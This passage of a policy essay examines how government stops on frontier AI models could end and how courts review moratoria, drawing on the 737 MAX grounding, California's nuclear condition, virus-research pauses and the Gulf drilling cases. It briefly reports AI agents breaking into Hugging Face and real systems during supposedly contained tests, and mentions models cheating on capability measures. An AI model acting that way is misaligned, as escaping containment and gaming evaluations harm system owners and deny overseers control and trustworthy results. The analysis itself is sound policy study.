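Anthropic's experience in June makes that fear more credible, because the government never published the standard it applied. Lieu cites the episode in arguing for his own bill, writing that Washington had to improvise with "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options". His bill defines the incidents it covers and allows milder measures than a full shutdown. It does less to prevent an arbitrary order from lasting, because it sets no expiry date for orders and no criteria for restoring a system.

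A high casualty threshold makes it harder for an official to use an order to punish a company for an unrelated reason. So do written reasons, published test methods, short time limits and a statement of what the company must fix. The FRONTIER Act has most of these protections, but it requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has already published a method for it. With those protections, Congress could lower the threshold to ten casualties or count repeated incidents together without giving officials unlimited discretion. The case for a high threshold is stronger when an order's time limits and reasons are weaker.

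### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In two House committees since 23 July, with 11 co-sponsors by mid-November |
| Trahan's revision | Summary circulated on 19 November, with no bill text a week later |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, with no further action by June 2026 |
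| Anthropic's draft | Shown to lawmakers, with no published text in October |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation, with no published text in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | In committee in both chambers |

The FRONTIER Act has been referred to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*), as has the Risk Evaluation Act (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. House Democrats have just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which should help him bring the bill back if it lapses.

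Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Members disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and he could veto a bill. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Passing most bills over a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes.

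## What ends a stop: aircraft, reactors, virus research and embryo editing

The bills before Congress differ in how a stop would end. The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to state what a developer has to fix, while the AI Kill Switch Act sets no criteria for bringing a system back. Four American stops in other fields show how much the conditions for ending a stop can matter.

| Stop | What it covered | Exit condition | Who could bring that about | How long it lasted |
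|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX (2019) | Two aircraft models | The regulator finds the ban no longer necessary | Boeing, by repairing the design | 20 months |
| New nuclear plants in California (1976) | Every new fission plant in the state | A federally approved way to dispose of the waste permanently | The federal government | 50 years so far |
| Gain-of-function research (2014) | New federal money for some work on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | The government adopts a policy on such work | The federal government | 38 months |
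| Trials of heritable embryo editing (2015) | Every such trial in the country | Congress leaves one provision out of a funding law | Congress | Renewed repeatedly |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports that dozens of countries, including Canada and the members of the European Union, grounded the plane before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. The FAA had been reaffirming that the plane was safe.

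The FAA followed on 13 March, three days after the second crash. Its grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites wreckage and satellite data that revealed similarities between the two crashes. The FAA had established only that the crashes might share a cause. That was enough to ground the aircraft because federal law allows the head of the agency to issue orders with immediate effect in a safety emergency.

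The order barred American airlines from flying the two MAX models and barred anyone else from flying them in US territory. Planes already in the air could land but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its certificate to operate. Boeing's older 737s and Airbus's competing planes kept flying, so airlines lost the use of part of their fleets but could still carry passengers.

The order had no end date. It would last until the FAA decided that the ban was no longer necessary to deal with the emergency, which gave Boeing very little guidance on what to do. But the FAA could permit flights without passengers for testing and repairs, and could issue experimental certificates for Boeing to test design changes. Boeing could therefore collect the evidence it needed to return the plane to service.

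The condition became specific once investigators understood the fault. Flight-control software called MCAS could push the plane's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and to leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

The FAA published its proposed repairs for public comment in August 2020. On 17 November it approved the new design, and the next day it issued a directive that made the repairs compulsory and began lifting the ban. According to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), owners had to correct each existing plane before it flew again, and newly certified planes had to match the new design. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots. An unrepaired MAX stayed grounded after the general ban ended.

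Some people doubted that the FAA was the right judge, since it had approved the original design. FLYING (2020) reports that the agency's head, Steve Dickson, had "100 percent confidence" in the repaired plane. It also reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the review and the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing. Foreign regulators were a partial check because they could keep their own bans until they were satisfied. Europe's regulator cleared the plane in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

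The repairs fixed the faults the investigation had found, but others remained possible. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 planes with the same kind of panel, and airlines inspected them and began flying them again about three weeks later. The stop was far shorter because inspectors knew what to look for this time.

### California's nuclear condition

In 1976, California's legislature barred new nuclear power plants until there was a solution for their waste. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) calls the result a moratorium, though the law is written as a condition.

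*Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code (2019) bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new fission plant until it finds that a demonstrated technology for permanent waste disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission must then report to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding by majority vote. The commission must re-examine a rejected finding, and if it reaches the same conclusion, both houses must pass a statute to overrule it. A companion section sets a similar condition on reprocessing, which recovers usable material from spent fuel.

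The disposal condition requires only an approved and demonstrated disposal method, not an open disposal site. But no power company can meet it by building a safer reactor. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, but that would not be enough by itself, because the law requires approval by an American agency.

In January 1978, the commission found that the condition had not been met because federal agencies had not approved a disposal technology, according to the court decision in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*. Three utilities asked the commission to reconsider, and it refused that March. Ryan (1978) reported the refusal to the federal nuclear regulator in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition Relating to Nuclear Reprocessing*.

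The federal government was supposed to begin taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998, but it failed to provide a solution. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent repository, but *AB 2647* (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026) describes the project's technical and legal challenges, licensing delays, management problems and rising costs. The state commission has never made the finding that would lift the ban, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1983.

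Companies may still apply, and the law requires the commission to process their applications, but the commission may not grant one until the condition is met. The right to apply is worth little in practice, since a company would have to pay for a long application with no prospect of building anything.

The ban exempted four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. The Diablo Canyon reactors began commercial operation in 1985 and 1986, about a decade after the law passed, and still supply just under 9% of the electricity generated in the state. They are due to close in 2029 and 2030.

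A bill to amend the ban died in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025). Another, from Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, would have exempted advanced reactors, as the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* explains. Legislators reduced the bill to a study before passing it, and the governor signed it on 30 September, so the ban remains in force. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), gives the Energy Commission until January 2028 to assess nuclear power and recommend changes to the law.

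Supporters of the ban think it has done its job. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) quotes Haakon Williams, director of the environmental group Committee to Bridge the Gap, as saying that the United States was "hardly any closer" to dealing with spent fuel than in 1976. Communities near San Onofre and Humboldt Bay still live beside tons of it. If the legislature wanted to avoid producing waste that nobody could dispose of, then 50 years without a new plant is the result it intended.

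Calderon replied that the state had made its choice for the technologies and needs of another era. She also pointed out that state agencies left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 modelling of a clean electricity system because of the ban. So for decades the ban had discouraged studies that might have led legislators to reconsider it.

New Jersey had a similar condition from the 1970s until April 2026. Fox 5 New York's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants* reports that the new law requires modern methods of storing waste in place of the old standard for removing it. The state replaced the condition with one that a company could meet, without solving the disposal problem.

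### Virus research

The 2014 stop on gain-of-function research was an explicit pause, which the government intended from the start to replace with regulation. Gain-of-function research here means work that makes a virus or other pathogen better at causing disease or spreading. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic and to develop vaccines and treatments, but an altered virus could escape from a laboratory.

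The NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes the pause to a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It encouraged scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. An agency head could make an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

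The pause would end when the government adopted a policy on which experiments could go ahead. Officials expected advisers to spend six months on recommendations and the government to spend another three writing the policy. They aimed to finish in under a year, but the process took until December 2017. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later said the pause had affected 21 projects and it had made exceptions for ten of them.

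Under the system that replaced the pause, a health department panel reviewed proposals likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. It considered the risks and expected benefits, whether there was a safer way to answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. After waiting three years for the government, scientists could now make a case for their own experiments. Only a few projects went through this review, partly because it covered a narrow class of work.

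The change lasted until May 2025, when the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered a new suspension on the grounds that the Biden administration had allowed dangerous work with too little oversight. The suspension covered much more than the 2014 pause. It applied to research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and involved any of seven listed outcomes, such as making vaccines less effective or recreating an extinct pathogen. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

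The government had 120 days to replace the existing policy, and the suspension was to last at least until it did. Meanwhile, the NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and planned to suspend funding for existing projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy permanently bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Work that might fall into that category can still get federal money after an enhanced review, which includes an independent government-wide body. The suspension thus ended in a red line for some projects and approval regulation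 for others, and the policy's effect will depend largely on how reviewers sort them.

Both stops worked by withholding public funding, and neither prohibited privately funded laboratories from continuing. The 2025 order set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on privately funded research. Withholding public funding would do little to stop frontier AI development, because companies pay for it themselves.

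### Embryo editing

In December 2015 Congress stopped clinical trials of heritable embryo editing by adding a short provision to the law that funds the FDA, without outlawing the editing itself. Heritable editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting person could pass on to children.

The provision bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application for a trial in which someone intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. Any such application counts as not received and cannot take effect.

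Without the second part, the provision might have allowed the trials it was meant to stop, because a drug trial can begin by default if the FDA does not object within 30 days. A company could have argued that its trial could go ahead because the FDA was barred from responding. Because the law treats the application as never received, the 30 days never begin.

A scientist with excellent evidence therefore gets the same response as one with none. The FDA doesn't refuse the application, so it lists no deficiencies and has no decision to reconsider. California's commission can at least process an application for a reactor, and the legislature specified a finding for it to make, whereas the embryo provision doesn't specify one.

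It also stops a treatment that Britain allows. Some women have faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and can pass on severe disease to their children. Doctors can replace the faulty mitochondria with a donor's. The FDA treats this replacement as a heritable change, so an American clinic cannot ask it to consider a trial. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and its fertility regulator decides on each case. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight babies born after the treatment.

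The stop is narrow in other ways. It does not cover editing that affects only the patient, and in December 2023 the FDA approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Privately funded scientists can also edit embryos in the laboratory if state law allows it and they do not try to start a pregnancy.

The provision is part of an annual funding law, so it expires unless Congress renews it. Congress repeatedly renewed it over the following decade. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft in 2019, but the full committee put it back within weeks. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, it applies only if the law funding the FDA repeats it or a stopgap extends the earlier terms.

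### What decides how long a stop lasts

Boeing lost money every month the MAX was grounded, and it was also the company that could repair the plane. In the other three cases, the people who wanted the stop to end could not end it. California's utilities could not approve a method of waste disposal and virologists could not adopt a federal policy, so they could only lobby officials who had less reason to hurry.

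It also matters who decides whether a condition has been met. A specialist agency can turn a vague condition into a list of repairs, as the FAA did, but it may be too close to the industry or reluctant to admit an earlier mistake. Giving elected politicians a say makes the decision more accountable but less dependent on evidence. A California legislator could vote against the commission's finding because nuclear power was unpopular, although by law the resolution would have to give reasons.

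Deadlines helped less than one might expect. Both virus policies took more than three times as long as planned, and scientists bore the burden of the delay. The embryo provision does expire every year, but it is easy to renew because it is a few lines in a large law that Congress needs to pass anyway. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders would be harder to renew, because the commerce secretary would have to find each time that the danger still existed. A deadline is therefore most useful when the authority must justify the stop again to extend it.

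The more a stop covers, the more urgently people need it to end. Travellers had other planes while the MAX was grounded, so the FAA could take 20 months before letting it fly again. Aviation law also gave the FAA a practical way to decide which planes to ground, because every aircraft has an approved "type design" and planes with the same design probably share its faults. AI has no equivalent. Models from rival companies may share a weakness because they learned from similar data, and two versions of one company's model may behave quite differently after further training. An AI regulator that found a serious fault would have to choose between stopping one model, which might leave others with the same fault in use, and stopping many that were sound.

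### Exit conditions in AI pause proposals

PauseAI (2024) proposes that nobody train models beyond GPT-4's level until developers know how to make them safe and governments can keep them under democratic control. The proposal would cover any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (adjustable numbers), took more than 10^25 operations to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. A treaty signed by every UN member would set up an international agency to approve large training runs and deployments.

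PauseAI's plan resembles aviation regulation in two ways. It names a certifier, which many pause proposals do not, and it would have training runs approved individually, so one developer could proceed while another waited. But it sets a stricter standard. The FAA did not require Boeing to guarantee that the MAX would never crash again, whereas PauseAI would allow training above the GPT-4 level only if its safety "can be guaranteed", and no number of tests can guarantee safety.

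A developer would need something closer to a mathematical proof, which nobody can produce for current models. If PauseAI replaced "guaranteed" with a stated level of risk and described the evidence the agency would accept, its proposed pause could become approval regulation. That change would help developers more than doubling the computing threshold.

PauseAI's condition for deployment is also strict, since the agency could allow a release only if the model had no dangerous capabilities. Fable 5 had hacking abilities behind protective classifiers, so it would presumably fail however well the classifiers worked. A developer could pass by removing the hacking abilities, but that may also remove the skills that people use to defend their systems.

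PauseAI accepts that the pause may never end. It writes that if nobody can find out how to control such systems, governments should never allow anyone to train them. This answers the complaint that the condition may be impossible to meet, if the systems are as dangerous as PauseAI believes. California's environmental groups make much the same argument about nuclear waste. In both cases, someone who thinks the danger remains will not see the length of the stop as evidence of a mistake.

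The 2025 superintelligence statement is harder to apply because it doesn't specify who decides whether scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely, or whether public support is strong enough. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 AI researchers, 700 thought superintelligence could be developed safely, 200 were unsure and 100 expected disaster. Some people would call that a broad consensus, while others would object that 100 researchers expected disaster. A law based on the statement would need to specify whose opinions count, how large a majority is enough, and whether the prohibition returns if public support later falls.

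In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing set a similar condition. They said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that a proposed use was appropriate. They gave no way to measure consensus, and their statement had no legal force. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies set out strict criteria under which trials might go ahead, which did not include societal consensus. The next year a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court in China later sent him to prison.

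The superintelligence statement calls for a legal prohibition, so a scientist or company that violated the ban could face penalties. But a company that published strong evidence of safety could still have to wait for its competitors' scientists to agree, and some of them might prefer that the company stay stopped.

Some bills would give the task to the government instead. The Sanders and Casar pause would last until a federal agency exists to protect the public, which is close to the exit condition for the 2014 virus pause. It is easy to tell when such a condition has been met, and the virus pause did eventually end this way. But if Congress expected to create the AI agency in one year and overran as badly as both virus policies did, developers would wait more than three years. Congress could set a date for the pause to lapse, but training might then resume before anyone was ready to review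 it.

An AI pause also has to let researchers gather the evidence that would end it. Test pilots could fly the MAX without passengers, but American doctors cannot run even a small trial to find out whether heritable editing is safe. PauseAI's plan would allow research on models below its threshold, but results from a weaker model may not apply to a stronger one. A regulator could license a few larger training runs in isolated facilities, as the FAA licensed test flights. However, test flights mainly endanger the people on board, while an AI system could cause harm outside the facility. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was meant to be contained.

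## How courts treat moratoria, delays and refused licences

A company can go to court if it cannot get a stop lifted or cannot get a decision. Judges have reviewed stops on drilling, genetically modified crops, nuclear power and house-building. They rarely had to decide whether a stop was a moratorium or strict licensing, because the law required them to decide a different question.

| Stop | Legal question | Result |
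|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | Did the government justify stopping every rig? | A judge blocked the moratorium, and the government issued another |
| Drilling permits after the moratorium, 2011 | Did the government take too long to decide? | The judge ordered decisions within 30 days, and an appeals court put the order on hold |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU, 1999 to 2003 | Did the EU delay approvals without good reason? | Yes |
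| New nuclear plants in California, from 1976 | Did federal law leave the state free to ban them? | Yes |
| Building at Lake Tahoe, 1981 to 1984 | Did the government automatically owe landowners compensation? | No |

### One failed rig and 33 stopped wells

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new deepwater drilling for six months, including work on 33 wells that already had permits. This was a pause because no company could exempt a rig by showing that it was safe.

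Companies that service the rigs sued, and on 22 June 2010 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. It issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A judge may not overturn a decision just because they prefer a different policy, but the agency has to connect its decision to the facts and consider obvious alternatives.

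Judge Martin Feldman found that Salazar had probably done neither. The safety report behind the moratorium discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the order applied from 500 feet. The report didn't analyse the danger from the 33 other wells or estimate how long the new safety measures would take. It also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, although eight of them publicly disagreed with it. Nothing showed that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new rules, which the regulations allowed.

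Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* quotes David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group, who used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He said that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. The FAA did much the same with the 737 MAX, but it grounded only planes that shared a design, and Salazar likewise had to show that the rigs shared a fault.

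He had some evidence of one. A study had found that the devices meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal a well failed on three of six rigs tested. Feldman could not see how this supported a limit of 500 feet. That is a fair criticism of the limit, but failures on half the rigs tested are also a reason to worry about untested rigs.

If a US agency stopped every frontier developer after one model's break-in, it would face the same demand for evidence. It could point out that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests. To cover a third developer, it would have to explain why that company's models or test facilities were likely to share the weakness.

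Congress would not face this demand if it passed a moratorium itself, because the rule against arbitrary decisions applies to agencies. Courts could still review whether the law was constitutional, but Mark and Scher note that ordinary economic restrictions need only a rational connection to a legitimate government interest. The Sanders and Casar pause would therefore be easier to defend than the same pause ordered by an official, unless judges treated it as a restriction on speech.

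### What the injunction achieved

The injunction did not restart drilling. According to *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* (Drew, 2010), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused on 8 July by two votes to one to suspend the injunction, because Salazar had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling during the appeal. Four days later, Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and imposed a second, which might allow drilling by companies that met stricter safety standards.

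Feldman thought the second moratorium made no substantial changes to the first. But on 29 September the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal over the injunction as moot, because the moratorium Feldman had blocked no longer existed. Salazar lifted the second moratorium in October. The Fifth Circuit never decided whether either moratorium was lawful.

Feldman later held the Interior Department in contempt for evading his injunction, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that finding in 2012. According to Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), the majority called its decision narrow and found no clear and convincing evidence that the department had violated the injunction's terms as Feldman had drafted them. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented because she thought the department had in effect kept the first moratorium in place. The Supreme Court declined to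 hear the case in December 2013, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013).

An AI developer could win in the same way and still be unable to work. If an agency can replace a blocked order with a similar one, the developer has to start its court challenge again. A stop of a few months may also end before any appeals court has ruled on it. The developer might also hesitate to restart an expensive training run while protected only by a temporary injunction.

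The drilling industry suffered less harm than Feldman had feared. Drew cites a New York Times report from late August that only two of the 33 deepwater rigs in the Gulf had left, and that unemployment claims were in the hundreds, not the thousands. But companies may have kept their rigs in the Gulf partly because of Feldman's ruling, so the low losses don't prove that the moratorium alone would have done little economic harm. Drew also says that Feldman weighed the economic harm to the public but apparently gave little weight to the environmental harm.

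### Permits that nobody decided

The government did not resume issuing drilling permits when the moratorium ended. Before the spill, it had taken about two weeks on average to process an application. By February 2011, five applications affecting Ensco, a company that rents out rigs, had been pending for four to nine months.

In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), Ensco asked for a decision, whether approval or refusal, on five drilling permit applications. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ordered the government to decide all five within 30 days. Judge Feldman, who also heard this case, accepted that Salazar could choose whether to require permits, but held that once he required them, he had to grant or refuse them within a reasonable time. The drilling law set no deadline for permits, so Feldman applied the 30-day limit it set for decisions on exploration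 plans.

Courts can order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed something the law requires. They usually consider six points:

- whether the time taken follows a "rule of reason";
- whether Congress gave a timetable or some other sign of the speed it expected;
- whether human health and welfare are at stake, which makes delay harder to excuse;
- what other important work the agency would have to put off;
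- whose interests the delay harms, and how badly;
- whether the agency acted improperly, although a delay can be unreasonable even if it did not.

Feldman contrasted Ensco's case with an earlier one in which the FDA had missed its legal deadlines on generic drug applications. The court in that case refused to help one company because moving its application up would have pushed others back. In Ensco's case, the drilling agency had apparently decided no applications for the kind of work the moratorium had covered. "Where there should be a queue, there is instead an untended pile," Feldman wrote. A developer seeking a court order would have a stronger case against an AI regulator that decided no applications than against one that was slow with all of them.

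In late February the government approved its first deepwater permit since the spill. In March the Fifth Circuit put the 30-day order on hold during the appeal, without explanation, according to JURIST's *Fifth Circuit gives government more time to decide on offshore drilling permits* (2011). By 10 May, when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled again, the dispute covered nine applications. The agency had approved three and sent the other six back for changes, most of them more than once. One application had first arrived over a year earlier.

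A 30-day deadline would likewise do little to constrain an AI regulator that could return a safety case as incomplete every 29 days. Both sides in Ensco's case suggested letting the agency meet the deadline by returning an application with clear instructions. Feldman said he might have considered that approach if the delays had not already been so long. A licensing law could allow one return and then require a decision.

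In June, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana wrote that Ensco had settled with the government and that Feldman had cancelled the 30-day injunction at their joint request. The 30-day deadline therefore rests on one trial judge's view. The main limit on any such order, from any court, is that it can require an agency to decide but not to approve. An AI regulator with inconclusive test results could comply by refusing the licence, and the developer would then have to show that the refusal was arbitrary.

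Although Feldman rejected first a blanket stop and then a failure to decide, he had also ruled that the government could lawfully require the permits, provided it did not use them to delay drilling on purpose.

### How a trade panel proved an undeclared moratorium

The EU went much longer without approving a genetically modified crop, but it denied having a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which appointed a panel to judge the dispute. In September 2006 the panel found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by USTR, the office that handled the American complaint.

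According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the moratorium was "general" because it applied to every pending application. The panel found that five member states, the European Commission, or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act.

Several kinds of evidence supported this finding. The EU gave no final approvals during the period. In June 1999 the five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) had publicly declared that they would try to have new approvals suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing these crops. Together they had enough votes to block an approval in the Council of member states. The Commission did not make full use of its power to push applications through without the Council's agreement. Officials had also spoken publicly of a moratorium, and the histories of individual applications were consistent with one.

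The lack of approvals alone would have been weak evidence, since every applicant might have submitted poor data, but the governments' declaration made that explanation much less likely. If an AI regulator approved nothing for two years, a court would similarly want to know whether the models had failed their tests or officials had decided in advance not to approve any.

WTO members have agreed to base food and plant safety measures on scientific evidence. The panel did not find that the moratorium broke this rule, because it treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to postpone decisions on safety rather than as a safety measure. It did find that the EU had broken a separate rule, which requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay".

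The panel considered a delay undue if the EU had no good reason for it, whatever its length. The EU said it was waiting for better legislation and that the science was still developing. The panel did not accept either as a reason to hold up every final decision. The EU could have judged each crop on the evidence available, and refused it or attached conditions if necessary. According to IISD's report on the provisional ruling, the EU had unduly delayed the approval of 24 products.

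Some member states had gone further and banned crops that the EU had already approved. The panel judged those bans under the scientific rules and ruled against the governments because no adequate risk assessment supported the bans. A government therefore needs scientific evidence to justify banning a product, but if it postpones the decision, it has to justify the delay.

The panel suggested that a general moratorium might be justified if new evidence cast doubt on all the products at once, for as long as it took to assess that evidence. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* likewise argues that the ruling leaves room for some moratoria. The EU also kept its right to assess crops before approving them, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*.

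The complaining governments got little practical relief from winning this point. The EU had approved a sweet maize in 2004, so the panel treated the moratorium as over and made no recommendation about it. The rules the panel applied cover food safety and animal and plant health, so they would not govern a stop on AI models. The panel's reasoning is more useful because it shows how a court could identify a moratorium that officials deny.

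### A state's reasons for a nuclear ban

In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the US Supreme Court openly treated California's condition on new nuclear plants as a moratorium and still upheld it. Utilities had argued that federal law overrode the condition. The Atomic Energy Act reserves radiation safety to the federal government but leaves the states their traditional power over the need for electricity, its cost and land use.

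California said its reasons were economic. If nobody could take a plant's spent fuel, the plant's storage might fill up and force it to close, and customers would bear an unpredictable cost. The justices accepted this and declined to search for hidden motives among the legislators. The majority added that a state moratorium based on fears about radiation would have been unlawful. Two justices disagreed with that point but still voted to uphold the moratorium.

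The same condition could therefore be legal or illegal depending on the state's reason for it. This would matter for AI if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because states could no longer require approval of a model because of catastrophic risk. A state that wanted to limit training might instead restrict data centres, citing their use of electricity and water. Developers would presumably call this a pretext, but the 1983 ruling suggests a court might accept the purpose the state gave if it was plausible.

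### Compensation for a stop

A company might accept that a stop is legal but ask the government to compensate it for its losses. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and a rule that removes all of a property's value can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property.

A planning agency halted most building on sensitive land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that time. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three.

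The majority reasoned that a temporary ban does not make land worthless, because the land regains its value once the owner may build again. A court should consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action in each case. The justices suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism, but they did not set one year as a limit. They also worried that automatic compensation would make ordinary permit delays too expensive and push planners into hasty decisions.

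That last concern depends on seeing a moratorium as similar to a slow permit. Chief Justice William Rehnquist distinguished the two in his dissent because he thought owners expect some delay when they apply for a permit, but not a years-long ban on all building.

AI developers could argue that a frontier model, unlike land, would probably be obsolete after a 32-month ban on its use. This argument is stronger for a finished model than for a training run that has not begun, because a company barred from starting a run can still use its chips for other work. The argument would not guarantee compensation, because a court would also consider how dangerous the model was and whether the developer should have expected regulation.

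### What a US licensing law would have to provide

A regulator first needs authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency could not reshape the electricity market without clear authorisation, because the question was too important to rest on vague wording. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. In a paper finished in September 2025, Mark and Scher concluded that no federal agency could require approval for frontier models under existing law. The standards agency NIST cannot enforce its standards, and the Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market.

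The June order against Anthropic complicates their conclusion, because the Commerce Department used existing law to stop two models. No court ruled on whether the law allowed this. The FRONTIER Act would be a much safer legal basis, because it was written to stop AI models.

A regulator must next write rules that can survive a court challenge. If it set a limit on METR's time horizon measure, for example, it would have to give good reasons beforehand for counting cheating as failure or as success. Otherwise, a developer could call either choice arbitrary.

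According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review a significant proposed rule, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take about eight months, not counting the agency's own drafting. Approval to collect information from developers can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these steps.

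Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read this exception narrowly. In the Gulf drilling cases, Feldman found the government's new safety requirements unlawful because it had issued them without the required notice and comment, even though they followed a deadly explosion. Congress would therefore do better to write a fast procedure into the law than to leave an agency to claim an emergency each time it updates a test.

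The regulator would also have to follow a general rule on federal licences, section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or withdraw a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to comply, unless the holder broke the rules wilfully or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

The second exception could cover most stops that matter for frontier AI. A regulator could not easily use it against a company that had filed a form late, but could use it after a model had escaped from a test. The developer might then have no real chance to respond until after the stop had begun.

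Under section 558(c), a company that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity also keeps its old licence until the agency decides. Delay therefore harms a developer waiting for a first licence but helps one that already has permission to run a model. A law could give the regulator a separate emergency power to stop the use of a dangerous model while a renewal decision is pending.

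Anthropic could not have relied on these protections in June. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including section 558(c) and the usual route to court review of arbitrary decisions or unreasonable delay. This gives officials who want to stop a model quickly a legal reason to prefer export controls to an ordinary licensing law.

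### Free speech and the licensing of models

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher argue that a licensing requirement for AI models could survive this objection more easily than restrictions on research.

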